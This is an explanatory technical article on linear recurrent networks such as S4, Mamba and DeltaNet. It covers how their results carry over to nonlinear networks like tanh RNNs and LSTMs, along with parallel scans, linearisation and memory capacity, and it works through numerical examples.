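# Linear recurrent networks as a theoretical model: which exact results hold for nonlinear networks and which do not

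## What is a linear recurrent network, and where can nonlinearity enter?

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequences, such as text, speech or sensor readings. It processes one element at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the state, which holds whatever information the network retains from the elements so far. In a linear recurrent network, the new state is a linear function of the old one, because the network multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a contribution from the current input. This rule is simple enough that theorists can work out the network's memory, expressive power and parts of its training exactly, so they often use it as a stand-in for networks that are harder to analyze. How well the results carry over depends a great deal on where the nonlinearity sits in those other networks.

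### The update, unrolled

Write x_t for the input at time t and h_t for the state, a vector of N numbers with one number per unit. The recurrence is

h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t

where the matrix A acts on the old state and the matrix B writes the input into it. A readout then turns the state into an output, in the simplest case y_t = C h_t. Training sets A, B and C, and in the basic model they stay the same at every step.

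Start from an empty state, h_0 = 0, and substitute:

h_1 = B x_1

h_2 = A B x_1 + B x_2

h_3 = A² B x_1 + A B x_2 + B x_3

In general, h_t is the sum of A^j B x_{t-j} over all ages j from 0 to t−1. The state is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and the weight on each input depends only on its age, not on its value or on the other inputs. Doubling every input therefore doubles every state, and adding two input sequences produces the sum of their states.

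After the readout, the weights are C B, C A B, C A² B and so on. This list is the impulse response, the output that follows a single input of 1. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4, a sequence model with layers of this kind. They train S4 using the impulse response instead of updating the state one step at a time, which lets the computation run in parallel.

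### Modes that fade, persist, oscillate or explode

The powers of A determine how long an input lasts, and eigenvalues make those powers easy to read. An eigenvector of A is a direction v that A only rescales, so A v = λ v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A pattern along v becomes λ^j v after j steps. Almost every square matrix has a full set of eigenvectors once complex numbers are allowed. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to rewrite A as P Λ P⁻¹, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. In eigenvector coordinates, the network separates into N independent units, or modes, each with its own λ.

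If a unit follows h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + x_t and receives an input of 1 at the first step and zeros afterwards, its state runs 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and so on. Half of the input's effect is gone between six and seven steps later, and about a third remains after ten. If the input is 1 at every step instead, the state climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

With a factor of 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, and a steady input of 1 drives the state towards 100. At 1, the unit keeps a running total of its inputs, which loses nothing but grows without limit under a steady input. At 1.1, an input of 1 grows to 117 after 50 steps. At −0.9, the effect of an input fades as fast as it does at 0.9 but changes sign at every step.

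Even when a unit is stable, longer memory tends to make its state larger. Orvieto and colleagues calculate that under random inputs of unit variance, the expected squared state tends to 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is about 5 for λ = 0.9 and about 50 for λ = 0.99. They rescale the input to each mode to compensate. Whatever the value of λ, different input histories can also produce the same state. With λ = 0.9, for example, a state of 0.81 could come from an input of 1 two steps ago or an input of 0.81 just now.

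An oscillating mode takes two real units. Let the first unit's new value be −0.9 times the second's old value, plus the input, and let the second's new value be 0.9 times the first's old value. After a single input of 1, the pair runs through

(1, 0), (0, 0.9), (−0.81, 0), (0, −0.729), (0.6561, 0)

which is a quarter turn and a shrinkage by 0.9 at each step. The eigenvalues are 0.9i and −0.9i. In general, a complex eigenvalue with magnitude r and angle θ turns the pair by θ and scales it by r, so the magnitude sets how long the trace lasts and the angle sets the rhythm.

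A readout from the first unit alone weights past inputs by 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66 and so on. Its output reaches about 5.3 when the input repeats the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, but settles at 0.55 when the input is a constant 1. The two units therefore act as a filter tuned to a period of four steps.

The Linear Recurrent Unit, the layer that Orvieto and colleagues designed, stores such a pair as one complex number and sets λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ). Training can then move ν and θ freely while the magnitude stays below 1, which guarantees stability. (The complex numbers are a convenience: *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models* (2024) gives the equivalent form with real two-by-two blocks.)

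Eigenvalues alone do not fully describe a linear network's behavior, though. Suppose a network has two units, and each step copies the first into the second and discards the second's old content. The pair holds the previous input perfectly for one step, even though the matrix's only eigenvalue is 0, which would suggest no memory. This is one of the rare matrices without a full set of eigenvectors. Even when the eigenvectors exist, changing to their coordinates can be useless in practice. For the matrix from which S4 starts, Gu and colleagues show that this change involves entries as large as 2^(4N/3), on the order of 10²⁵ for 64 units.

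### Four places for a nonlinearity

A network made only of linear parts can compute only linear functions of its inputs, however many layers it has (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026, *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*). Useful networks therefore include a nonlinear function, which can go in four places.

Nonlinearity can enter at the **readout**, where the output becomes y_t = g(h_t) for some nonlinear g, often a small feedforward network. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) studies this arrangement. The state is still a weighted sum of past inputs, so every exact statement about what it contains remains true. The nonlinear readout changes only what can be extracted from the state.

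**Between layers.** Here the outputs of one recurrence pass through a nonlinear function before they enter the next. Lizaire and colleagues set the two options side by side. Leaving out constants, and writing u_t for what arrives from the layer below, a conventional recurrent layer computes

h_t = σ(V h_{t-1} + U u_t)

while a layer with nonlinearity only in depth computes

h_t = V h_{t-1} + U σ(u_t).

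In the second line, σ is applied outside the recurrence, so the layer's state depends linearly on its own past. S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit have this form in each layer, although the network as a whole is nonlinear.

Nonlinearity can enter through the matrix A if the network computes it afresh from each input, so that h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t). This recurrence can still be unrolled. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the general form, in which the weight on an old input is the product of all the matrices since that input arrived, rather than a power of A. The weight therefore depends on the inputs that followed as well as on the old input's age. *MACROCAST* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, describes such a recurrence as linear in the state but nonlinear in the inputs, which means that doubling the inputs no longer doubles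 the output.

Mamba, a sequence model from 2023, is the best-known case. DeltaNet is another, and a less obvious one. Its state is a matrix S that stores associations between keys and values, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, describe each step as a correction. The network looks up the value that S currently returns for the new key k, compares it with the desired value v, and moves S towards v by a fraction β. This sounds like an update that depends on the state in some complicated way. But the lookup S k is itself linear in S, and k, v and β all come from the input, so the rule rearranges into

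S_t = S_{t-1}(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

which is an old state times a matrix, plus a new term.

Nonlinearity can enter through the **state update itself**. In the classical network, h_t = tanh(A h_{t-1} + B x_t). The function tanh is close to the identity near zero and saturates for large arguments, meaning that it flattens towards 1 or −1. This keeps the state bounded, but inputs of 5 and 10 to a unit whose state is zero produce almost the same new state. In a linear unit, their contributions to the state would stay in the ratio one to two at every later step.

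The eigenvalue method also stops working, because tanh acts on each unit separately, and applying it before a change of coordinates gives a different result from applying it after. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a dense recurrence seems to reduce to separate complex modes only in the linear case.

The amount of this last kind of nonlinearity can vary. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, build networks in which only P of the units pass through a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. The on-off pattern of those units divides the state space into 2^P regions, and the update is linear inside each. They keep the readout linear so that any nonlinear computation has to happen in the recurrence.

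### Why Mamba's gates differ from an LSTM's

The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) are the standard recurrent networks with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives. At first sight the GRU's update looks linear:

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t-1} + z_t h̃_t

where z_t is the gate and h̃_t a candidate for the new content. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, prove that a one-dimensional special case of their own model takes almost the same form, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t. The whole difference lies in what the gate depends on. In Mamba, g_t is a function of x_t alone. In the GRU, both z_t and h̃_t are functions of x_t and h_{t-1} together.

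Suppose the input is 8 and sets a Mamba-style gate to 0.25. Old states of 0, 2 and 4 then become 2, 3.5 and 5. The new states are equally spaced, like the old ones, as linearity in the state requires (up to a constant that the input supplies). If the gate instead depends on the old state through the sigmoid σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), the same three states become 4, 7.28 and 7.93. The first gap has grown and the second has shrunk, so the update is no longer linear in the state.

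The LSTM has the same dependence, but it is less obvious. Its cell state follows c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t c̃_t, which again looks linear, but the gates f_t and i_t and the candidate c̃_t depend on the previous output h_{t-1}, which is a gated tanh of c_{t-1}. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) show in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* that removing h_{t-1} from the gates and candidates turns both the LSTM and the GRU into input-dependent linear recurrences. They also remove the tanh on the candidate, but this isn't necessary for linearity in the state, because once h_{t-1} is removed the tanh acts only on the input.

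In a two-layer Mamba, the second layer's gates depend on the first layer's outputs, and therefore on earlier inputs. They don't depend on the second layer's own state, so each layer's update is still linear in that layer's state.

Gu and Dao note that "gated" once meant control over what enters a recurrent state and now often means any multiplication between two signals, including multiplications within a single time step. The word therefore doesn't identify where a nonlinearity enters the network. Multiplications within a single time step belong with the nonlinearities between layers.

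| Network | What happens to the old state | Class |
|---|---|---|
| S4, Linear Recurrent Unit | multiplied by a fixed matrix | time-invariant linear recurrence |
| Mamba | multiplied by a diagonal matrix that depends on the input | input-dependent linear recurrence |
| DeltaNet | multiplied by an input-dependent matrix that mixes units | input-dependent linear recurrence |
| tanh network | passes through tanh | nonlinear recurrence |
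| LSTM, GRU | helps to set its own gates | nonlinear recurrence |

The order in which matrices are multiplied generally affects their product if they mix units, as DeltaNet's do, but not if they are diagonal, like Mamba's. This difference matters for tracking a state that changes with each input.

### Two meanings of "linear RNN"

Authors use "linear RNN" (recurrent neural network) for two different classes of network. Lizaire and colleagues mean a network with fixed weights and no activation function. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), Merrill, Jiang and colleagues mean a network whose update uses an input-dependent matrix A(x_t). *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) uses the term the same way. The claim that linear RNNs compute only linear functions of their inputs is a theorem for the first class and false for the second. Gu and Dao, by contrast,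 reserve "linear recurrence" for the fixed-matrix case and describe Mamba's recurrence as not linear.

Some recent papers distinguish types of linear recurrence more carefully. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates time-invariant from time-varying memory, and *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) separates input-independent from input-dependent transitions. It is safest to call any update that is linear in the old state a linear recurrence, and to add "time-invariant" or "input-dependent" when a claim holds for only that type.

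### What can happen to a linear result

Applying a theorem that holds for linear recurrences to a network with a nonlinear update has four possible outcomes. A single unit, h_t = tanh(a h_{t-1} + x_t), is enough to produce all of them.

A result for the linear unit may hold unchanged for the tanh unit. For example, if either unit starts from a state of zero, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every later state. This is exact for the tanh unit because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

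An exact result for the linear unit may hold only as a bound for the nonlinear one. Suppose a = 0.9 and the unit is run from two different starting states with the same inputs. In the linear unit, the gap between the two runs is multiplied by exactly 0.9 at each step. Tanh never widens a gap, so in the tanh unit the gap shrinks at least that fast. This bound can be very loose. Under a steady input of 3, once the tanh unit has settled near saturation, a small gap shrinks more than six-hundredfold at each step.

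A result for linear networks may hold in a nonlinear network only when signals are small. Tanh turns 0.1 into 0.0997, an error of 0.3 per cent, so the linear formulas are accurate over a few steps as long as the state stays near zero. But tanh turns 2 into 0.96, so the formulas are useless for states that large.

The linear analysis can also fail. With a = 1.5, the linear unit's state grows without bound from any starting state except zero. The tanh unit, with no further input, instead settles at about 0.86 or −0.86, depending on the sign of its starting state, so it stores one bit indefinitely.

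## Why do theorists start with linear recurrences, and what lets a result carry over?

Theorists start with linear recurrences because they can solve them, which they usually can't do for nonlinear ones. But the linear formulas can fail for a single tanh unit, so applying a linear result to a nonlinear network requires a separate argument. Several such arguments exist, and they apply to different cases.

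### What linearity buys

To solve a recurrence is to write its output as an explicit formula in the inputs. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation and Optimization Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this for a network that runs in continuous time, with a state that changes at the rate W h + U x. Its output is

y(t) = ∫₀^∞ cᵀ e^(Ws) U x(t − s) ds

which is again a weighted sum of past inputs, with an integral in place of the sum and the matrix exponential e^(Ws) in place of A^j. The question of what such a network can learn becomes a question about which functions of s the weights cᵀ e^(Ws) U can match. Li and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that the linear case already shows the key effects of dynamics on learning. For nonlinear networks that is a bet, though a reasonable one.

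The formula exists because responses scale with their inputs and add together, a property called superposition. There are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 zeros and ones, and a nonlinear network's final output may have to be computed separately for each. For a time-invariant linear network with one input and one output, the 100 numbers of the impulse response determine the final output for every sequence.

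Linearity also separates the effect of noise from the effect of the input. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) add Gaussian noise to the units of a linear network and can directly write down the normal distribution of its state. The input shifts the mean of this distribution without changing its spread. In a saturating network, a strong input also changes how much the noise affects the state.

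Theorists can also apply existing engineering tests to linear networks without modification, because engineers have designed feedback systems around the same kind of equation for about a century. Harry Nyquist published his stability test in 1932. Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960 supplied tests for whether inputs can drive the state to any value and whether the state can be determined from the outputs.

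The saving is less obvious for training, since backpropagation gives exact gradients for any network on a given batch of data. What Vastola and Rajan can calculate exactly is the gradient of the average error over all random inputs. A single unit shows how. Suppose a unit with recurrent factor a and readout weight w should imitate one with factor 0.9 and weight 1. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the long-run mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the two impulse responses:

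w²/(1 − a²) − 2w/(1 − 0.9a) + 1/(1 − 0.81)

At w = 1 and a = 0.5, the error is 2.96 and its slope with respect to a is about −4.2, so gradient descent increases a. We can follow learning from start to finish by differentiating the expression for the error, without simulating data.

Linear recurrent networks are informative about learning because their learning equations are nonlinear. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, draw on the example of deep linear feedforward networks, which can express only trivial functions but learn in complicated ways. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives long plateaus followed by sudden drops in error for such networks, a pattern that also appears in simulations of nonlinear ones. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*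 (2020) reports that a linear recurrent network on a simple task shows phenomena similar to those of nonlinear networks on harder tasks. These similarities are a good reason to study the linear case, but they don't establish where the similarity ends.

Lizaire and colleagues use linear recurrences for a different reason, to separate two effects of depth. In an ordinary recurrent network, an extra layer adds both another nonlinear function and another set of states, so either could explain an improvement. Without activations, any improvement from depth must come from the recurrence.

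### Four steps in two rounds

Linear recurrences are also used in large language models. Standard attention compares each token of text with the earlier ones. *LeapQuant* (Stoica, 2026) describes a growing use of hybrid designs that replace standard attention with layers that keep a fixed-size recurrent state. Its tests cover the Qwen, Kimi and GLM model families. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) presents a hybrid with 48 billion parameters that uses a version of DeltaNet's update with finer gates. At a context of a million tokens, this hybrid generates text up to six times as fast as a comparable model with full attention.

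These layers are practical largely because they train in parallel. That is surprising at first, since h_4 depends on h_3, which depends on h_2. But linear steps merge. Write the step "multiply by a, then add b" as the pair (a, b). Doing (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) has the same effect as the single step

(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂).

Take a = 0.9, a starting state of zero and the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4. One step at a time, the states are 1, 2.9, 5.61 and 9.049. With several processors, the same calculation takes two rounds:

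- **Round one.** One processor merges steps 1 and 2 into (0.81, 2.9), while another merges steps 3 and 4 into (0.81, 6.7). Since the starting state is zero, h_2 = 2.9.
- **Round two.** One processor computes h_4 = 0.81 × 2.9 + 6.7 = 9.049, while another computes h_3 = 0.9 × 2.9 + 3 = 5.61.

This is the parallel scan, and *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) works through the same four steps with matrices. The scan requires merging to be associative, meaning the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result. With enough processors, the number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the sequence length, so a million steps take about 20 rounds.

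Composing nonlinear steps generally doesn't produce a simpler function. Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* that composing two linear functions gives another linear function, whereas composing two quadratics gives a quartic. Composing ten quadratics would give a polynomial of degree 1,024.

The scan has in turn influenced how the networks are designed. Merging two steps with full N-by-N matrices requires multiplying the matrices, which takes on the order of N³ operations, compared with N² for applying one matrix to a state. Martin and Cundy (2017) therefore used only diagonal matrices in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*. Their scan sped up training by as much as nine times on sequences of 65,536 steps, though it was slower than the serial method on sequences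 of 16. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues note in *ParaRNN* (2025) that Mamba's matrices are diagonal for a similar reason.

### Small signals

The broadest argument for carrying results over is that tanh networks can closely approximate any linear network. Multiplying a linear network's input weights by a small number ε and dividing its readout by ε leaves the output unchanged, because the readout reverses the shrinking of the states. If tanh is then applied in the update, the network approximates the linear one more closely as ε gets smaller, because tanh(u) is roughly u − u³/3 near zero. The approximation holds for bounded inputs over any fixed number of steps, and over unlimited time if the linear network is stable.

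The unit h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t-1} + x) with a constant input x shows the size of the error.

| Input x | Linear unit settles at | Tanh unit settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.95 |

A tanh unit can approximate the linear unit in the last row, which settles at 10, if we shrink its input and multiply its state by the same factor. An input of 0.1 with the state multiplied by 10 gives 5.0. An input of 0.01 with a multiplier of 100 gives 9.7, and an input of 0.001 with a multiplier of 1,000 gives 9.997.

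The longer a unit's memory, the smaller its state must be for the linear formula to stay accurate. The 0.3 per cent error of a single tanh step at 0.1 grows to 3 per cent in the settled state of the first row, because the unit carries each step's error forward. For small states, the settled value satisfies (1 − a)h + h³/3 ≈ x, so the linear formula is accurate only if h² is much smaller than 3(1 − a). With a = 0.99 and x = 0.001, the linear unit again settles at 0.1, but the tanh unit settles at 0.082. With a = 1 and the same input, the linear unit never settles, and the tanh unit settles at about 0.14. This need for smaller signals is one reason why the scale of the input matters so much for memory capacity. Small signals are also a problem in a noisy network, because a readout that magnifies the signal magnifies the noise too.

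A GRU or an LSTM can also approximate a linear recurrence. If its gates ignore both the input and the state, they are constant, and the network is nearly linear when its signals are small. But as the signals in a tanh network shrink, the network always approaches a linear recurrence with a fixed matrix, not one that depends on the input. This argument therefore doesn't extend results on input-dependent recurrences such as Mamba or DeltaNet to tanh networks.

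Constructions for linear networks tend to transfer to nonlinear ones. If a time-invariant linear network with N units can do a task, a tanh network with N units can do it to any desired accuracy, given enough numerical precision, by keeping its signals small enough that tanh is nearly linear. Impossibility results don't transfer, because the tanh network can also use large signals, so a limit proved for linear networks needs a separate proof for tanh networks. Merrill and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that nonlinear recurrences can solve problems that no linear recurrence can, even one with input-dependent matrices.

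Many theorems combine the two kinds of claim. For instance, showing that an extra layer helps requires a construction with that layer and a proof that no network without it would suffice. Lizaire and colleagues suggest that their result on the efficiency of depth may be relevant to other recurrent architectures, since the gain doesn't essentially come from the activation function. The small-signal argument supports this for the construction, but leaves open whether the impossibility proof also carries over.

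### Linearisation around a fixed point

Signals don't have to be small in absolute terms if the state stays close to a resting point. A fixed point h* is a state that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input. If δ_t is a small displacement from it, then

δ_{t+1} ≈ J δ_t

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of each unit's sensitivity to small changes in every unit's old value. For the tanh unit above, J is the single number 0.9(1 − h*²). At the three settled states in the table it equals 0.89, 0.67 and 0.08. After five steps, a small disturbance has kept 56 per cent of its size in the first case, 14 per cent in the second and about four millionths in the third. The eigenvalue analysis is sound at each point, but it describes a different linear unit each time, and the unit under the strongest input forgets fastest.

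In a trained network, researchers have to find such points numerically. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) starts from states that the network visits and adjusts each one until an update with no input barely changes it. Its networks include an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) uses the same idea for networks on memory tasks, keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidate points and records the largest eigenvalue magnitude at each. Many of these are slow points rather than true fixed points, so the state also drifts slightly at every step, and the drift adds up over a long delay.

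The usual justification is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites. Close to a fixed point, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, provided that the point is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of J has a magnitude of exactly 1. But a linear unit needs an eigenvalue of 1 to hold a value indefinitely, so the theorem does not cover this case. For example, if h_t = tanh(h_{t-1}) with no input, a state of 0.5 falls to 0.12 after 100 steps, whereas under the linearisation at zero it stays at 0.5. The 2021 paper acknowledges this gap and reports that it has not caused major trouble in practice. Line attractors, the lines of nearly stationary states in the sentiment networks, still require care because the eigenvalue along such a line must be close to 1.

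A network can also be linearised along a whole trajectory, as already happens in training. Danieli and colleagues point out that the backward pass, which computes the gradients, is linear in any recurrent network. The error signal at one step is the next step's signal multiplied by a transposed Jacobian, plus a new term. So exact results on products of matrices apply unchanged to the gradients of tanh networks and LSTMs, once the states are known.

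ParaRNN computes the nonlinear forward pass with Newton's method. It starts with a guess for all the states, linearises every step around that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and repeats from the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough for the modified LSTM and GRU cells that Danieli and colleagues trained, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the worst case, though, the method needs one repetition per time step, which would eliminate the speedup. The theorem of Merrill and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that any method could be fast for every nonlinear recurrence.

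### Networks that are linear in pieces

If the activation function consists of straight segments, the linear formulas hold exactly within each region of the state space, however large the signals. For example, a unit might multiply its state by 1.5 and cut off the result at −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, its state goes through 0.15, 0.225, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.76, as the linear formula predicts, then reaches the cut-off and stays at 1. Simple algebra in each region finds both stable states, −1 and 1.

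Units that replace negative values with zero can reproduce a linear network exactly, but this takes twice as many units, because one unit carries the positive part of a value and another the negative part. Brenner and Koppe add that enough linear pieces can approximate any sufficiently smooth system arbitrarily closely. In their almost-linear networks, they record which nonlinear units are on at each step, so they know which linear system applies.

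The pieces are hard to combine because twenty such units already divide the state space into about a million regions, and stability in every region doesn't guarantee stability overall. Suppose one matrix moves twice the second unit's value into the first unit and clears the second, and another does the same with the units swapped. Applying either matrix repeatedly erases any state within two steps, but alternating them can make a state four times as large every two steps. Input-dependent linear recurrences have the same problem because their inputs determine which matrix comes next.

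### Several stable states, switching and chaos

Some nonlinear behavior has no linear counterpart. A linear update can't have two isolated resting states, as the tanh unit with a = 1.5 does at 0.86 and −0.86. If two states both satisfy h = A h + b, then so does every point on the line between them, and a small push along that line moves the state permanently.

Linear models also fail to reproduce switching, for a related reason. If the tanh unit starts at 0.86 and receives a single input of −1, its state drops to 0.28 and then climbs back. A single input of −2 takes it to −0.61, and it then settles at −0.86. In a linear unit, the second input would have exactly twice the effect of the first at every later step. Linearisation at 0.86 gives a factor of 0.39 per step and predicts a recovery from both inputs. This prediction is right for small inputs, but it omits the boundary at zero, below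 which the state settles at −0.86 instead. Brenner and Koppe count gating, selective recall and switching by context among the things that linear dynamics lack for this reason.

In a chaotic network, two almost identical states move apart exponentially even though both remain bounded. Two runs of a linear network on the same inputs differ by A^t d_0 after t steps, where d_0 is the initial gap. If that gap grows exponentially, at least one of the runs must grow without bound. Saturation lets nearby states separate while keeping them bounded. The product of the Jacobians along a trajectory measures how quickly nearby states separate from it, but the Jacobian at a single fixed point can't establish that the network is chaotic.

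## How many past inputs can a network of N units hold?

The state of a network with N units is a list of N numbers. If the inputs are independent and the readout is linear, the network can hold at most N past inputs, whether it is linear or not. Almost every linear network reaches this limit, but a saturating network can fall far short of it, depending on how large its inputs are.

### Measuring memory one delay at a time

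Herbert Jaeger introduced the standard measure in 2002. He had in mind echo state networks, whose recurrent and input weights are random and fixed, so that training sets only the readout. Feed such a network a long stream of independent random inputs with mean zero, then try to reconstruct the input from k steps ago as a weighted sum of the numbers in the present state. The capacity at delay k is the fraction of the input's variance that the best weights w recover:

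MC_k = 1 − min_w E[(x_{t−k} − wᵀh_t)²] / Var(x)

MC_k equals 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if the state does not help. The memory capacity, MC, is the sum of MC_k over all delays, starting with the present input at k = 0.

For a single linear unit, h_t = a h_{t−1} + x_t, we can work this out by hand. With inputs of variance 1, the state has variance 1/(1 − a²) and its covariance with the input from k steps ago is a^k. The recovered fraction is the squared correlation, so

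MC_k = (1 − a²) a^(2k)

and these terms add up to 1 for any a between −1 and 1. With a = 0.5, the unit recovers 75 per cent of the variance of the present input, 19 per cent of the previous one and 5 per cent of the one before. With a = 0.9 it recovers only 19 per cent of the present input, but still 2.3 per cent of the input from ten steps ago. A slower unit reaches further back and recovers each recent input less well.

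A shift register divides its capacity differently. In a register of three units, each unit passes its content to the next at every step, so the state is (x_t, x_{t−1}, x_{t−2}). The readout recovers these three inputs perfectly and recovers nothing about older ones, so the total capacity is 3.

### Why no network exceeds N

Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) prove in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* that with independent inputs, the total memory capacity can't exceed N, whatever the update rule. A linear readout performs equally well if the N units are replaced by N linear combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. MC_k is then the sum, over these combinations, of the squared correlation with x_{t−k}. For each combination, the squared correlations with all the past inputs add up to at most 1, because independent inputs account for separate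 parts of its variance. Summing over the N combinations therefore gives a total of at most N.

By the same argument, a network reaches the limit exactly when fixed weighted sums of past inputs account for all the variance of every combination of its units' states. In a linear recurrence they always do, since the state is a weighted sum of past inputs. In a nonlinear network, some of the variance usually comes from powers and products of inputs, which this measure ignores. The same bound therefore holds for nonlinear networks, but they are not guaranteed to reach it.

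Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017) note in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off* that Jaeger left open whether linear networks are always best for a large capacity. The bound partly answers this for independent inputs, because a nonlinear network can at most match a linear network that reaches N.

The bound of N requires the inputs to be independent. Suppose that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. A single unit that holds only the present input, with no recurrence, then accounts for 25 per cent of the variance of the previous input, about 6 per cent of the one before, and so on. Including the present input, its total is 4/3, which exceeds the bound of 1 because the inputs carry information about one another. For dependent inputs, Gonon and colleagues prove a higher bound, which is 3N in this example.

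### The rank of the controllability matrix

For linear networks there is an exact formula. Place side by side the columns

B, A B, A² B, …, A^(N−1) B

to form the controllability matrix. Each column is the trace that a single input of 1 leaves in the state after 0, 1, 2 or more steps. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions among these traces, or in other words how many of the state's N numbers the inputs can really set separately. For the three-unit shift register the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the rank is 3. If two separate units both have a = 0.9 and receive the same input, they hold the same number up to a scale factor. The rank is 1, and so is the capacity.

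Jaeger had shown that the capacity is N exactly when the rank is N. Gonon and colleagues prove that the capacity equals the rank in general, which people in the field had long taken for granted. (Their theorem excludes some matrices with an eigenvalue of 0, the shift register's among them, but there the direct count gives the same answer.)

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, give a short proof for the full-rank case. Let G be the covariance matrix of the state for inputs of variance 1, which is the sum of (A^j B)(A^j B)ᵀ over all j. The capacity at delay k works out as

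MC_k = (A^k B)ᵀ G⁻¹ (A^k B)

This is the trace of G⁻¹ (A^k B)(A^k B)ᵀ. The terms (A^k B)(A^k B)ᵀ sum to G over all k, so the total is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is N.

Random weights give full rank with probability 1 if the entries are independent and come from distributions in which no single value has positive probability. Two linear networks of the same size with such weights therefore have the same capacity, even if their designs differ. Ballarin and colleagues also show that, under the conditions of their proof, even the individual MC_k depend only on the eigenvalues of A and not on the input weights B.

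The eigenvalues still strongly affect which inputs the network holds. Suppose 100 units form a ring, the input enters at one unit, and each unit passes its content to the next, multiplied by 0.99. This network recovers 87 per cent of the input variance at each of the first 100 delays, 12 per cent at each of the next 100 and under 2 per cent at each of the 100 after that. With a factor of 0.9, it recovers almost all of the variance at each of the first 100 delays and almost none at longer delays. In both cases, the fractions recovered at all delays sum to 100.

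### Why simulations found less

For years, researchers who measured the capacity of linear networks on a computer reported values below N, and some proposed designs to raise the capacity, such as sparse or circular connections. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical error.

The formula requires the inverse of G. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a random matrix turns it towards the few directions with the largest eigenvalues, so each new column A^k B adds less that is not already in the earlier columns. In simulations, this new part usually shrinks faster than exponentially. With commonly used random matrices, G then has eigenvalues below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the relative precision of standard computer arithmetic. The software treats these eigenvalues as zero, so it counts only the directions it can still resolve. Random orthogonal matrices largely avoid the problem because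 they rotate vectors without concentrating them in a few directions.

Estimates from simulated data can also be too high, and can even exceed the theoretical maximum. At long delays, the estimated MC_k is too large by about N/(T − k), where T is the number of time steps in the simulation. With 100 units and 10,000 steps, the error is only about 0.01 per delay, but it adds up to about 5 over 500 delays.

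Ballarin and colleagues conclude that efforts to maximize the theoretical capacity of linear networks were misdirected, since it is almost always at its maximum already. That seems right, but the low estimates still reflected a practical limit, because if double-precision arithmetic can't resolve part of a state, a readout on the same computer can't use it either. Even the well-behaved ring stores its oldest inputs faintly. With 100 units and a factor of 0.9, the readout has to magnify the input held in the last unit about 34,000 times to recover it, and a little noise inside the network would be enough to spoil this. Some of the designs that seemed to raise the capacity may instead have made more of it usable.

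### What saturation does to the count

The equality can fail for saturating networks, depending on the size of the inputs. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) prove in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* that the same network can have a capacity of N for small inputs and 1 for large ones.

The network follows h_t = φ(A h_{t−1} + B x_t), where φ acts on each unit separately. The proof uses a simplified activation function in which φ(u) equals u when |u| < δ and equals 1 or −1 when |u| > D, for some constants δ and D. Each input is +σ or −σ with equal probability. The norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, must be below 1.

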